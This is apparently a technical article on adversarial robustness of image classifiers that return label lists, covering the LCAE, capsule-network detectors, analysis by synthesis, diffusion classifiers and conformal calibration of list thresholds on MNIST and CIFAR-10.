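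Every other label receives less than 3%, so even the next smallest error is about thirty times that of label 1. Because these shares are all well below 10%, the list contains only label 1. The outlier probability for an error of 0.0002 is about four in a million, too small to affect the result.

The paper's printed formula for the distance between binarised images lacks an absolute value, which it needs to reproduce these figures. Without it, signed differences can cancel, so a missing stroke in one place offsets an extra stroke in another. The differences can also sum to a negative number, which would give a label a negative share.

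Suppose a sloppier digit has a combined error of 0.002 for the label 9, 0.003 for the label 7 and 0.03 for each of the other eight. The reciprocals are 500 for 9, 333 for 7 and 33 for each of the others, which add up to 1,100. Label 9 gets 45%, label 7 gets 30% and each of the others gets 3%, so the list grows to "9, 7". If the image is really a 7, the list includes the correct label, whereas a rule that returns only the label with the lowest error would have returned 9.

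### The labels still compete

Suppose an attacker improves the reconstruction under 9 and changes nothing else. The error for 9 falls from 0.002 to 0.0002, and its reciprocal rises from 500 to 5,000. The total is now 5,600, and the share of label 7 drops from 30% to 6%. Label 7 disappears from the list even though its reconstruction error has not changed.

This happens because the shares have a fixed total, like the confidences of an ordinary network. Yu and Gao convert errors into shares, so whether a label is listed depends partly on the errors of the other labels. A classifier that listed every label with a reconstruction error below a fixed value would have avoided this and kept the 7.

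How much they bring back follows from the formula. Compare the right label, with error E_y, with the label that has the smallest error. Even if the other eight labels contribute nothing, the right label's share is at most

1 / (1 + E_y / E_min),

and this exceeds 10% only if E_y is less than nine times E_min. A right label whose error is nine or more times the smallest error can therefore never be on the list, however good its reconstruction is by any absolute standard. Because E is a product, a factor of nine can arise from a factor of only three in each of the two distances.

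An attacker can remove the right label from the list by making its reconstruction worse or by making a wrong label's reconstruction much better. The second method is limited because the decoder can reconstruct a 7 only so well from the block for 9. But the attacker can also combine the two, for example by tripling the right label's error and cutting the wrong label's error to a third.

Because the two distances are multiplied, a reconstruction that matches the input in every binarised pixel has D_l = 0 and therefore E_l = 0, which makes 1/E_l infinite. A program needs to set a minimum value for the error. When D_l is close to zero, a few pixels determine the result. If two labels have equal pixel errors, one whose binarised reconstruction differs from the input in one pixel gets ten times the share of one whose reconstruction differs in ten.

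The 10% threshold also usefully limits the length of the list. When the outlier probability is negligible and the ten shares add up to 100%, at least one label must exceed 10% unless all ten are exactly equal, so the list is practically never empty. It also can't contain all ten labels, because their shares would add up to more than 100%. Changing the threshold changes these limits and the average length.

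### What the existence theorem proves

Yu and Gao prove that there are CAE networks that separate the classes correctly and also rebuild almost all images closely. The theorem shows that these two tasks are compatible in principle, which was open to doubt because both use the same hundred numbers and the decoder receives only a tenth of them at a time.

The existence proof does not show that training will find such a network. Training starts from random parameters and follows the gradient of the loss on a finite set of images. The result depends on the data, the size of the network and the starting point.

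It also does not show that the network would resist attack. "Almost all" refers to volume in the space of possible images, and an attacker does not choose images at random from that space. For example, a network might fail whenever one particular pixel has a brightness within 0.0001 of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and be right on all other images. The failures make up only 0.1% of the volume. But every brightness is at most 0.1 from one of the five values, so an attacker can make the network fail on any image by changing that pixel by at most 0.1. A robustness theorem would have to show that the failures are far from natural images, which does not follow from their small total volume.

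### The encoder is the weak point

The guarantee based on reconstruction distance requires an exact search for the best code. It does not hold for the CAE, because all ten reconstructions depend on codes that the encoder estimates in a single pass.

Take a clean image x whose reconstruction under the right label is within a of it in L2. After a perturbation δ of length at most ε, the encoder computes a new code from x + δ, and the decoder draws a new picture from that code. The triangle inequality then gives only

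‖(x + δ) − x̂_y(x + δ)‖ ≤ a + ε + ‖x̂_y(x + δ) − x̂_y(x)‖.

The last term is the distance the attack moves the reconstruction. It would not appear with an exact search, but it can be large in a CAE. In the earlier example, with a = 2 and ε = 1, an exact search kept the error at or below 3. If the attack moves the reconstruction by 5, the error can reach 8, even though the clean image's code would still give an error of 3 or less.

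Neither term of the ordinary loss limits this movement. The adversarially trained version should reduce it, because the inner loop searches for perturbations that spoil the reconstruction as well as ones that change the label. But this training covers only the training images and the attack used on them, and it gives no guarantee for new images.

Schott and colleagues recognised the same problem in their own design, which also compares reconstructions under each digit. For each class, they trained a separate variational autoencoder, whose encoder returns a range of likely codes instead of one. They used the encoders only during training, because an encoder is "itself a neural network susceptible to adversarial perturbations". At test time they searched directly for each class's best code. So giving each label its own encoder would not fix this problem in the CAE, although sharing one may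 make an attack easier, since a single change to its early layers affects all ten blocks.

### What the list costs to compute

The LCAE takes little computation because of the shortcut through the encoder. An ordinary classifier needs one pass through one network, and the single-label CAE needs one encoder pass and one decoder pass. The LCAE needs one encoder pass and ten decoder passes, and a graphics processor can run the decoder passes in parallel.

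The direct search of Schott and colleagues takes far more computation than the LCAE. For each of the ten classes, they tried 8,000 random codes, took the best one, and improved it with 50 steps of gradient descent. That is 80,000 codes and 500 gradient steps for one image, while the LCAE tries ten codes. A program could decode the random codes once and reuse the pictures, but it would still have to compare each input with all 80,000 of them.

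The LCAE needs more decoder passes and a longer code as the number of labels grows. A task with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 decoder passes per image and, at ten numbers per label, a code of 10,000 numbers. Decoding only the twenty or so labels with the highest block sums would reduce the number of passes. But the list would then depend again on the scores it was supposed to bypass, and an attacker could remove the right label by pushing its sum out of the top twenty.

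Training takes less computation than making all ten reconstructions would, because the decoder rebuilds each image only under its correct label. Each training example needs one encoder pass, one decoder pass, and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Adversarial training multiplies this computation by roughly the number of steps in the inner loop.

### Repeating the work

Anyone rebuilding the LCAE must choose between the two losses, correct the binarised distance and decide what to do when an error is zero. Yu and Gao cite the CAE in a later paper on a different defence, *Robust and Information-theoretically Safe Bias Classifier against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), but no other group appears to have published a replication of the list classifier.

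## Other ways to check a label by reconstruction

Other groups have built networks similar to the CAE and attacked them with methods that take the reconstruction into account. Three years before Yu and Gao, *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) divided the last hidden layer of an ordinary image classifier into one block per class. Scoring and reconstruction worked as in the CAE. *DARCCC* used the reconstruction to detect attacks, not to list labels, but its results and those of a follow-up paper are good evidence of how such a network behaves under a well-designed attack.

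### Capsule networks

The block design was a side experiment for Frosst and colleagues, who were mainly interested in capsule networks. The layers of these networks consist of small groups of neurons called capsules. Each capsule outputs several numbers that together describe whether a feature is present and what form it takes. The final layer has one capsule per class, and the decoder rebuilds the image from one of them.

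Their detector works much like the single-label CAE. It flags an image as an attack if the L2 reconstruction error under the predicted label is above a threshold, which they set so that the detector falsely flags 5% of clean validation images.

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) compares three networks of equal size: a capsule network, the block network, and a network that rebuilds the image from its whole last hidden layer without selecting a class. It reports the undetected rate, the share of all attacked images that the network both misclassifies and fails to flag. On MNIST, with an L∞ radius of 0.3, projected gradient descent changed the label of at least 99% of images in every network, but the detector caught all of them. An attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for a small L2 change had an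 undetected rate of 19% for the capsule network, 28% for the block network and 63% for the network that doesn't select a class, so selecting one class's code helped. On SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, at least 90% of these attacks got past the detector in all three networks.

The detector also caught many images that were damaged but not attacked. When Qin and colleagues changed the contrast of MNIST digits, the capsule network misclassified 92% of them, but the detector flagged every error. The block network misclassified 72%, and the detector missed nearly half of those errors.

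### The reconstructive attack

None of those attacks was designed to fool the detector, so both papers added one that was, which Qin and colleagues call the reconstructive attack. In their version, each round first changes the image to increase the network's error on the right label, then changes it to bring it closer to its reconstruction under the label the network now predicts. A weight β sets the balance between the two steps, and Qin and colleagues tuned it to find the highest undetected rate for each network and data set.

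The table gives the undetected rates when the attacker accepts any wrong label. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. The L∞ radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets.

| Network | MNIST, ordinary attack | MNIST, reconstructive | Fashion-MNIST, reconstructive | SVHN, reconstructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 0% | 37.9% | 75.5% | 97.5% |
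| Block network | 0% | 87.7% | 86.0% | 99.5% |
| Whole hidden layer | 0% | 70.5% | 90.0% | 99.9% |

Qin and colleagues stress that the attack succeeds less often when it also has to avoid detection. That is true of the capsule network on MNIST. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, the ordinary attack succeeded on 86% of images, while the reconstructive attack succeeded on 51% and was also undetected on only 34%. Against the block network, however, the success rate did not fall. It was 95% for the ordinary attack and 99% for the reconstructive one. Since the CAE shares the block layout, its single-label version is probably vulnerable too, unless adversarial training makes a large difference.

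Many of the successful attacks on the capsule network produced images that resembled the target class. For example, house numbers altered to be classified as "0" often looked like zeros to a person. A detector that accepts such an image as a zero is arguably correct. When an image is halfway between two digits, the best answer is a list of both. Qin and colleagues found that the attacked images for the ordinary networks mostly still looked like the original class.

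### Turning the detector into a list

Either network could produce a list if it rebuilt the image under all ten labels and compared the reconstruction errors. Qin and colleagues found that on clean MNIST images the correct capsule gives a much smaller error than the others, so the lists would usually be short.

Results on attacked images are less encouraging. Frosst and colleagues printed the reconstructions from all ten capsules for digits altered with the gradient-sign method, the attack behind the panda example. None looked sensible, including the one for the correct label. Yu and Gao had found that the correct label still gave a close copy, and they built the list classifier on that observation. Frosst and colleagues showed examples without giving a rate, and the two networks differ, so the correct label may give a close copy in one network but not in the other. If no label gives a close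 copy, a list with a fixed limit on the error would be empty, while the LCAE, which uses relative shares, would still rank the ten poor copies.

The undetected rates don't measure coverage, so they can't settle this question. The reconstructive attack improves the reconstructed image for a wrong label but isn't directly aimed at worsening the image for the right one. An attacker facing a classifier that returns a list would change the attack's second step to worsen the right label's image.

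### One generator per digit

Schott and colleagues avoided the encoder at test time by searching for the best code for each digit. Their method, analysis by synthesis, gives class c the score

s_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z) ],

where G_c is the generator for class c, σ sets the weight of the reconstruction error, and K(z) is a penalty for unusual codes. The penalty stops the generator for 9 from using a very odd code to imitate a 7.

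To turn the scores into probabilities, they used

p(c | x) = (exp(α·s_c) + η) / Σ_k (exp(α·s_k) + η),

with α as a scale and η as a small constant. The constant is useful for a list. If no digit fits the image, every exponential is tiny compared with η and all ten probabilities approach 10%. Without η, one label could get a high probability just because the other nine fit even worse, which is the problem the LCAE handles with a separate outlier probability.

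Schott and colleagues chose η so that the median probability of the predicted label on clean digits was 90%. When the top label has 90%, the other nine share 10%, so none of them can exceed the LCAE's threshold of 10% and the list has one entry. For an unrecognisable image, all ten probabilities are close to that threshold, so tiny differences would determine which labels are listed. A threshold a little below 10% would work better, because the list for such an image would then contain every label, showing that the classifier could not identify it.

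### A guaranteed radius for each image

The scores also allow a proof of robustness for individual images in L2. Let e_y be the distance between a clean image and its reconstruction under the right label y, and d_c the distance to the nearest image that the generator for a wrong class c can draw. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of length ε can raise e_y and lower d_c by at most ε each, so without penalties the right label would stay ahead as long as ε < (d_c − e_y)/2. With penalties, the bounds that Schott and colleagues derive for the two scores meet at

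ε_c = ( d_c² − e_y² − 2σ²(K_y − K_0) ) / ( 2(d_c + e_y) ),

where K_y is the penalty for the code used under y and K_0 is the smallest possible penalty. The guaranteed radius is the smallest ε_c over all wrong classes, or zero if that is negative.

On the MNIST test set this radius averages 0.69. The proof requires an exact search, because missing the closest image of a wrong class makes both d_c and the radius too large. Schott and colleagues think their search is nearly exact because the space of codes is small and smooth.

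The bound extends easily to lists, though the paper does not extend it. An attacker can push the right label off a list of the two highest-scoring labels only by making two wrong classes score above it at once, so the guaranteed radius is the second-smallest ε_c. For example, ignore the penalties and suppose that e_y is 2, the nearest wrong class is 5 away and the next is 7 away. The guaranteed radius is 1.5 for a single label and 2.5 for a list of two. An image of a 7 that resembles a 9 but no other digit would gain the most from the longer list.

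### Results in each norm

A guaranteed radius is usually much smaller than the change a real attack needs, so Schott and colleagues also ran a large set of attacks and recorded the smallest successful change for each image. They also tested a second version, Binary ABS, that turns every pixel black or white before scoring the image. Each cell below gives the median size of the smallest successful change, followed by the accuracy at a fixed radius.

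| Network | L2 (radius 1.5) | L∞ (radius 0.3) | L0 (12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Adversarially trained for L∞ | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

Analysis by synthesis did far better than the others in L2 but kept only 8% accuracy in L∞. This fits its use of L2 error, since small changes to every pixel add up to a large L2 distance. Binarising the pixels removes most of these changes, which explains why Binary ABS did better in L∞, but that version lost half its accuracy in L2.

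Even the good L2 result of analysis by synthesis is well short of the best possible. The method misclassified half of the digits at a radius of 2.3, where the best possible classifier of Dai and colleagues would still classify nearly all 1s, 4s and 7s correctly.

Schott and colleagues also designed an attack, Latent Descent, for their own model. It finds the wrong digit whose generator fits the current image best, moves the image 1% of the way towards that generator's picture, and repeats until the predicted label changes. It then searches back towards the original for the smallest change that still works. The median change it needed was 2.7, compared with 2.4 for DeepFool, a general attack, using estimated gradients. Against Binary ABS it needed 2.6, twice the 1.3 for all L2 attacks combined.

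When a purpose-built attack does worse than general ones, a better purpose-built attack probably exists. The search for codes also prevents attackers from computing exact gradients, and Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give their model an unfair advantage. Like DeepFool, Latent Descent stops as soon as a wrong label ranks first, so it would be a weak test of a classifier that returns a list.

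### Why photographs are harder

In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, analysis by synthesis classified only 54% of images correctly without any attack. Almost all the ink in an MNIST image belongs to the digit, but most of the pixels in a photograph of a bird may show sky or leaves, and rebuilding those well is weak evidence for the label "bird". Qin and colleagues make the same objection to their own method, arguing that it makes little sense to rebuild a whole scene with several objects from the code for one class. L2 distance is also a poor measure of similarity between photographs, since two photographs of the same kind of object can differ in nearly every pixel.

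A large background error is especially harmful to a rule based on ratios, such as the one in the LCAE. Suppose the background adds so much error that the right label has a total error of 10 and each of the other nine has 10.5. Shares proportional to 1/error are then 10.4% for the right label and 9.95% for each of the others. The list is correct, but if the error for one wrong label falls by 1%, that label joins the list, and if the error for the right label rises by 5%, all ten shares are equal and the list is empty.

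A better model of the images does not necessarily make a classifier robust. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on several earlier generative classifiers, which choose a label by estimating how probable the image is under each label or how probable each pair of image and label is. The attacks were tested on 512 CIFAR-10 test images with an L∞ radius of 8/255. SBGC classified 95% of the clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones, and JEM's accuracy fell from 93% to 8%. Evidently, a model can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still give badly wrong probabilities for slightly altered ones.

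### Repairing the image first

Some defences use reconstruction to clean an image before an ordinary classifier classifies it. MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published in 2017, learns what normal images look like without using class labels. It rejects inputs that are too far from normal images and moves the others towards them. According to Schott and colleagues, neither MagNet nor several similar defences proved effective, because many attacked images already look normal, which leaves little to repair, and the classifier that receives the repaired image is as fragile as before. MagNet also could not supply a list of labels, because it produces a single reconstruction with no label attached.

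The same thing happened to DiffPure (2022), a more powerful successor. It adds noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to denoise images), and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71% at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 45% by computing exact gradients through the whole process and averaging them over its random noise.

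They also noticed that the attack never made the diffusion model draw an object of a different class. The repaired picture still showed the right object, but with traces of the perturbation that misled the classifier that labelled it. This suggested that the diffusion model should choose the label itself.

### Scoring labels by denoising error

A diffusion classifier adds known noise to an image and asks the diffusion model to predict that noise, once for each label. If the label is right, the model knows what kind of object to expect and should predict the noise more accurately. The error for class c is

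e_c(x) = average over t and n of w_t · ‖n̂(x_t, t, c) − n‖²,

where t is the noise level, n the added noise, x_t the noisy image, n̂ the model's prediction and w_t a weight. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, so this is class-conditional reconstruction by another route. The probability of each label is then

p(c | x) = exp(−e_c) / Σ_k exp(−e_k).

These probabilities depend on the differences between errors, not their ratios, so a background that adds the same amount to every e_c has no effect on them. With errors of 10 for the right label and 10.5 for each of the others, as before, the right label gets 15.5% and the others get 9.4% each. Errors of 110 and 110.5 would give the same probabilities.

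Chen and colleagues return only the most probable label, but their method could return a list directly from the scores. As in the LCAE, a higher probability for one label still leaves less for the others, so a label can exceed a 10% threshold only if its error is less than about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) above the smallest error.

Chen and colleagues found that, with an optimal diffusion model, the classifier would keep 100% accuracy under attack. But they defined "optimal" using the test images as well as the training images. That model in effect compares the attacked image with a stored collection that includes the unattacked original, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would do on new images. With the real diffusion model, using denoising error alone, it kept 36% accuracy.

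The trained model's denoising errors on attacked images were much larger than the optimal model's. To reduce them, Chen and colleagues added a repair step before classification. It changes each pixel by at most 8/255, in five steps, to lower the denoising error computed without a label, since the label has not been predicted yet. They also tried the repair step with an ordinary classifier.

| Method | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
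|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Repair, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Repair, then denoising error | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Against L∞ attacks, most of the robustness comes from the repair step. Combined with an ordinary classifier, it reaches 72% accuracy, four points below the full method. This is a reason to keep the repair step when building a list from denoising errors, since the scores alone may not resist L∞ attacks. The paper reports only single-label accuracy, so it is unknown how often the right label stays near the top when it is no longer first.

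The 75.7% figure has held up under fairly careful testing, with one gap. Exact gradients through all five repair steps need too much memory, so the main attack used a shortcut that treats the repair step as if it returned the image unchanged. Chen and colleagues checked the shortcut on a version with one repair step, where exact gradients gave 69.5% and the shortcut gave 69.9%, and concluded that it was good enough. That is plausible, but they did not test exact gradients on the five-step version, and exact gradients lowered the figure for DiffPure. Another attack looked for images with a low denoising error, which the repair step would leave unchanged, and was slightly less effective than the shortcut. With 512 test images, chance could also move the result by nearly four points either way.

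### Proofs for diffusion classifiers

In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, the group (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) later tried to replace such tests with proofs, or certificates, for L2 changes. They first proved that the probabilities of a plain diffusion classifier change at a limited rate as the image changes. This limit guarantees the label up to an average radius of 0.156 on CIFAR-10 and can never guarantee it beyond 0.39.

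The same proof would give a larger guaranteed radius for a threshold list. If each probability changes by at most M per unit of distance, the top label cannot change within a distance of (p₁ − p₂)/(2M), where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, because one can fall while the other rises. If the top label is right, it stays on a list with threshold D up to a distance of (p₁ − D)/M, because only its own probability matters. With p₁ = 90%, p₂ = 10% and D = 10%, the list's guaranteed radius is twice as large. The paper does not draw this conclusion, and the proof does not guarantee that wrong labels stay off the list.

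Chen and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, to certify larger radii. Ordinary classifiers classify noisy images poorly, so Chen and colleagues rewrote the diffusion classifier to score them directly. The table gives the share of images for which the answer was right and provably could not change within a given radius. The ImageNet images were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

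| Data set | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the results at the first two radii were about six points better than the previous best. On ImageNet, accuracy on clean images was at most 54%, so much of the loss occurs before any attack. These certificates apply to the winning label of the voting version, not to the 2023 classifier with the repair step.

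### The cost of each label

A diffusion classifier runs a large network once for every label at every noise level, so K labels and T noise levels take K × T runs per image, far more than the LCAE needs. Certification multiplies this by the number of noisy copies of the image. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used 10,000 copies, ten labels and at least 100 noise levels. That comes to at least ten million runs per image, though their paper gives a figure ten times higher.

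The 2023 paper reduced the computation by modifying the network to predict the noise for all labels in one run, which removes the factor K but requires extra training. Using fewer noise levels barely affected accuracy on clean images but clearly reduced it under attack. The 2024 paper found that much of this loss came from giving each label different random noise. With the same noise for every label, the random part of the error largely cancels in comparisons between labels, and eight noise levels were enough to keep the accuracy.

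For ImageNet, the 2024 paper added a method called sift-and-refine, which quickly narrows the labels to a manageable subset and concentrates the computation on those. This subset is a list of candidate labels, but the classifier then picks one. A developer could return the whole subset instead, but would first have to measure how often an attack removes the right label during sifting.

Other researchers have changed the model instead. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes a diffusion classifier that needs less computation and adds an ordinary classification loss to its training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the diffusion model only during training, where its internal features and synthetic images improve adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The finished classifier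 runs at the usual speed, but it no longer produces a reconstruction for each label, so it can't use reconstructions to build a list.

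## Choosing the list size

A classifier's designer must decide how many labels it returns, whatever method it uses to score them. A longer list is more likely to contain the right label but is less useful when it does. Yu and Gao reported results for only one inclusion threshold, 10%, but their figures for unattacked images are detailed enough to show the effect of the extra labels.

### The price of the LCAE's coverage

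Yu and Gao ran both versions of their network on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The single-label CAE gave the correct label for 98.64% of them. The LCAE's lists had an average of 1.72 labels and a coverage of 99.97%, meaning that the list contained the correct label for 99.97% of the images.

| Labels on the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 5,712 | 2,122 | 1,500 | 560 | 104 | 2 |

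These lists contain 17,228 labels, of which 9,997 are correct and 7,231 are false inclusions. The CAE returned only 43 wrong labels, so the LCAE listed about 7,200 more wrong labels to gain 133 images, or about 54 per image.

This comparison favours the list because the CAE's 136 failures include 93 images that it rejected, and a rejection at least identifies an image for a person to check. A program that returned the CAE's label whenever there was one, and all ten labels whenever the CAE rejected the image, would have a coverage of 99.57% with an average of only 1.08 labels. The LCAE covers 40 more images than this program would, but it returns about 160 extra wrong labels for each additional image covered.

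The program would be a poor defence, since an attacker could target a wrong label that has a convincing reconstruction. But it shows which clean images get extra labels from the LCAE. The LCAE returned two or more labels for 4,288 images, and the CAE failed on only 136, so the CAE read at least 4,152 of those 4,288 correctly.

Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. One passage gives 39 wrong and 131 rejected images for the CAE, which does not fit an accuracy of 98.64%. The paper also counts all 5,712 one-label lists as correct, but it shows one that is wrong. Neither discrepancy noticeably changes the trade-off.

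### What a 10% threshold means

The LCAE gives each label a share proportional to 1/E_l, where E_l is the label's combined reconstruction error. Ignoring the outlier probability, the correct label y has a share of

1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠y} E_y/E_j),

which exceeds the threshold D only if

Σ_{j≠y} E_y/E_j < 1/D − 1.

For D = 10%, the right-hand side is 9. Each rival label counts towards this limit, and a rival with a better reconstruction counts for more. One rival with a ninth of the correct label's error is enough to reach the limit, as are three rivals with a third of the error each or nine rivals with the same error. An attacker can therefore moderately improve the reconstructions of several wrong labels instead of making one nearly perfect.

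A lower threshold allows longer lists and gives the correct label a larger allowance.

| Threshold D | Most digits on one list | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 7% | 10 | 13.3 |
| 4.5% | 10 | 21.2 |

The outlier probability makes the test stricter. The LCAE multiplies each share by 1 − P_outlier before comparing it with D, so a label needs a share above D/(1 − P_outlier). Only one clean test image, a badly written 0, had an outlier probability above 10%. Its value was 12.5%, so a digit needed a share above 11.4% to join its list. The list contained 0, 1, 2 and 8. Once the outlier probability reaches 90%, no digit can be on the list.

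### Relative, absolute and fixed-length rules

An absolute rule would list every label whose error is at most some fixed value T, regardless of the other labels' errors. However, it is hard to find one value of T that suits every image. Suppose a neat digit has an error of 0.0005 under the correct label and 0.01 under each of the others, while a sloppy digit has an error of 0.012 under the correct label and 0.03 under each of the others. With T = 0.005, the neat digit's list contains only the correct label, and the sloppy digit's list is empty. Raising T to 0.012 adds the correct label to the sloppy digit's list but puts all ten labels on the neat digit's list.

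Under the LCAE's relative rule, the neat digit's correct label gets a share of 69% and each rival gets 3.4%, while the sloppy digit's correct label gets 22% and each rival gets 8.7%. With a 10% threshold, both lists contain only the correct label. The rule therefore adapts to the quality of the handwriting, which an absolute rule cannot do.

A third option is to return the k labels with the smallest errors, but that list is equally long for easy and hard images, so the user can't tell from its length which digits are doubtful. Lists of three would contain 30,000 labels over the MNIST test set, compared with the LCAE's 17,228.

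A designer could also combine the rules and list a label if it passes either the relative or the absolute test. To keep the correct label off the list, an attacker would have to push its error above T and also reduce its share to 10% or less. Yu and Gao did not test such a rule, which would produce lists at least as long as the LCAE's.

### The three clean misses

The LCAE omitted the correct label from three clean test images. All three are 5s.

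| Image | Labels above 10% | Share of label 5 | Rank of label 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 3, 6, 8 | 8.27% | fifth |
| Second | 3, 9 | 4.68% | third |
| Third | 3 | 7.42% | second |

The paper's caption for the first image leaves out the 8, although its share is 12.5%. A threshold of 7% would put the correct label on the first and third lists, which would grow to five and two labels respectively. A threshold of 4.5% would put the correct label on all three lists, which would then have six, three and four labels. Fixed-length lists would need five labels each to do the same.

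A lower threshold would also apply to the other 9,997 images, and Yu and Gao do not report how much longer the lists for those images would become. The increase could be large for difficult digits, since the list for the badly written 0 would grow from four digits to seven at a threshold of 7% and to eight at 4.5%.

It would also be circular to choose 4.5% because it corrects the errors on these three images and then claim 100% coverage on the same test set. The next 10,000 digits might include a 5 whose correct label has a share of 3%, below the threshold. A designer needs to choose the threshold on one set of images and measure coverage on another.

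All three misses are 5s, which may not be a coincidence. If every digit were equally likely to be missed, three misses would all fall on the same digit only about one time in a hundred. The decoder may be worse at drawing 5s, which would make coverage for that digit lower than the overall 99.97%, but three misses are too few to be sure.

### Plotting coverage against list size

A curve of coverage against average list size would show the trade-off at each threshold. To draw one, a researcher lowers the threshold in small steps and records both values at each step. At a very high threshold most lists are empty, and at zero every list contains all ten labels and coverage is 100%. Yu and Gao published one point on this curve, at 1.72 labels and 99.97%. They could have computed the rest without running the network on clean images again, because each image's ten shares and outlier probability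 are enough to determine its list at any threshold.

The curve allows a fair comparison of two methods. If one has 99% coverage with 1.2 labels and another has 99.9% with 1.8, neither is clearly better until they are compared at the same coverage or the same list size. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) makes this point about lists of answers from language models, where one method's coverage was up to 6.5 percentage points below another's. Some coverage levels were also unreachable there, because a list cannot contain an answer that the model never produced. A digit reader can always reach full coverage by listing all ten digits.

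Every curve should also include a chance baseline. On average, k random labels give a coverage of k/10, which is 17% at the LCAE's average length of 1.72. Any working digit classifier easily beats that on clean images. A harder test adds random labels to the CAE's answers until they reach the same average length. This would recover about 20 of the CAE's 136 failures, whereas the LCAE recovered 133. The LCAE's extra labels are therefore far from random, though most are unnecessary.

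An ordinary network's two highest-scoring labels would be an even stronger baseline, as would the labels with the two highest block sums in the CAE's encoder. Without a comparison to one of these, the clean results do not show whether reconstruction chooses the extra labels better than a score that takes less computation.

### Calibrating the threshold on held-out images

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with one calculated from data. The usual version, split conformal prediction, sets aside n labelled images that played no part in training. As Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, the designer chooses an acceptable miss rate α and a score s(x, y) that is larger when label y fits image x badly. The threshold q is then the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score among the correct labels of the held-out images,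 where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new image, the classifier returns

Γ(x) = { l : s(x, l) ≤ q }.

Suppose a designer has 19 held-out digits, uses reconstruction error as the score, and wants 90% coverage. The formula gives ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 errors under the correct labels. If this threshold is 0.012, a new digit with an error of 0.004 under the label 9, 0.009 under 7 and more than 0.02 under every other label gets the list "9, 7".

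If the new digit comes from the same source as the other 19, its error under the correct label is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked. The correct label is on the list if that error is among the 18 lowest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. A bad network gets the same coverage as a good one, but with longer lists. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) therefore treats list size as the measure of performance once the method guarantees the coverage.

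Using reconstruction error as the score gives an absolute rule. If the score is one minus the label's share, the result is the LCAE's relative rule with D = 1 − q, apart from the outlier probability. With a threshold of 10%, Yu and Gao had three misses in 10,000 images. A target of 99% coverage allows about 100, so calibrating to that target would probably have given them a higher threshold and shorter lists, though the published figures do not show how much shorter.

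Very high coverage requires many held-out images. With 19 images, the highest coverage the method can guarantee without listing every label is 95%, and guaranteeing 99.97% requires at least 3,333. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out images, so the true coverage with any one set can differ from the target. For a 90% target, the difference is typically six or seven percentage points with 19 images and about one point with 1,000.

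The method works well in practice when its assumptions hold. Cresswell and colleagues calibrated lists for three tasks, with coverage targets of 93.5%, 91.5% and 97.9%, and measured 94.1%, 91.8% and 98.2% on new data. These figures are averages over all inputs, so coverage can be much lower for a single class or a group of difficult images.

The ranking argument assumes that the new image and the held-out images are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable. An attack breaks this assumption because the attacker chooses a change that raises the score of the correct label. In the example, suppose half of all clean digits have an error above 0.004 under the correct label. An attack that triples these errors pushes them all above 0.012, so coverage falls from 90% to 50% or less, and the calibration would not reveal the drop.

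Calibrating on attacked digits would restore the 90% guarantee, but only against the same attack, and an attacker who knows the threshold can choose a different attack. The guarantee can also fail without an attacker. Cresswell and colleagues point out that Babbar and colleagues invalidated it in an earlier human study by selecting the test images by hand.

### What a wrong label costs the user

How much harm a false inclusion does depends on who receives the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. One is an expert who always recognises the correct label if it is on the list, so only coverage matters. The other picks a label from the list at random. With the LCAE's lists for clean inputs, the expert would be right 99.97% of the time, but the random guesser only 74%. The random guesser would be right 98.64% of the time with the single-label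 CAE, so a list is worse than a single answer for a user who cannot tell which of its labels is correct.

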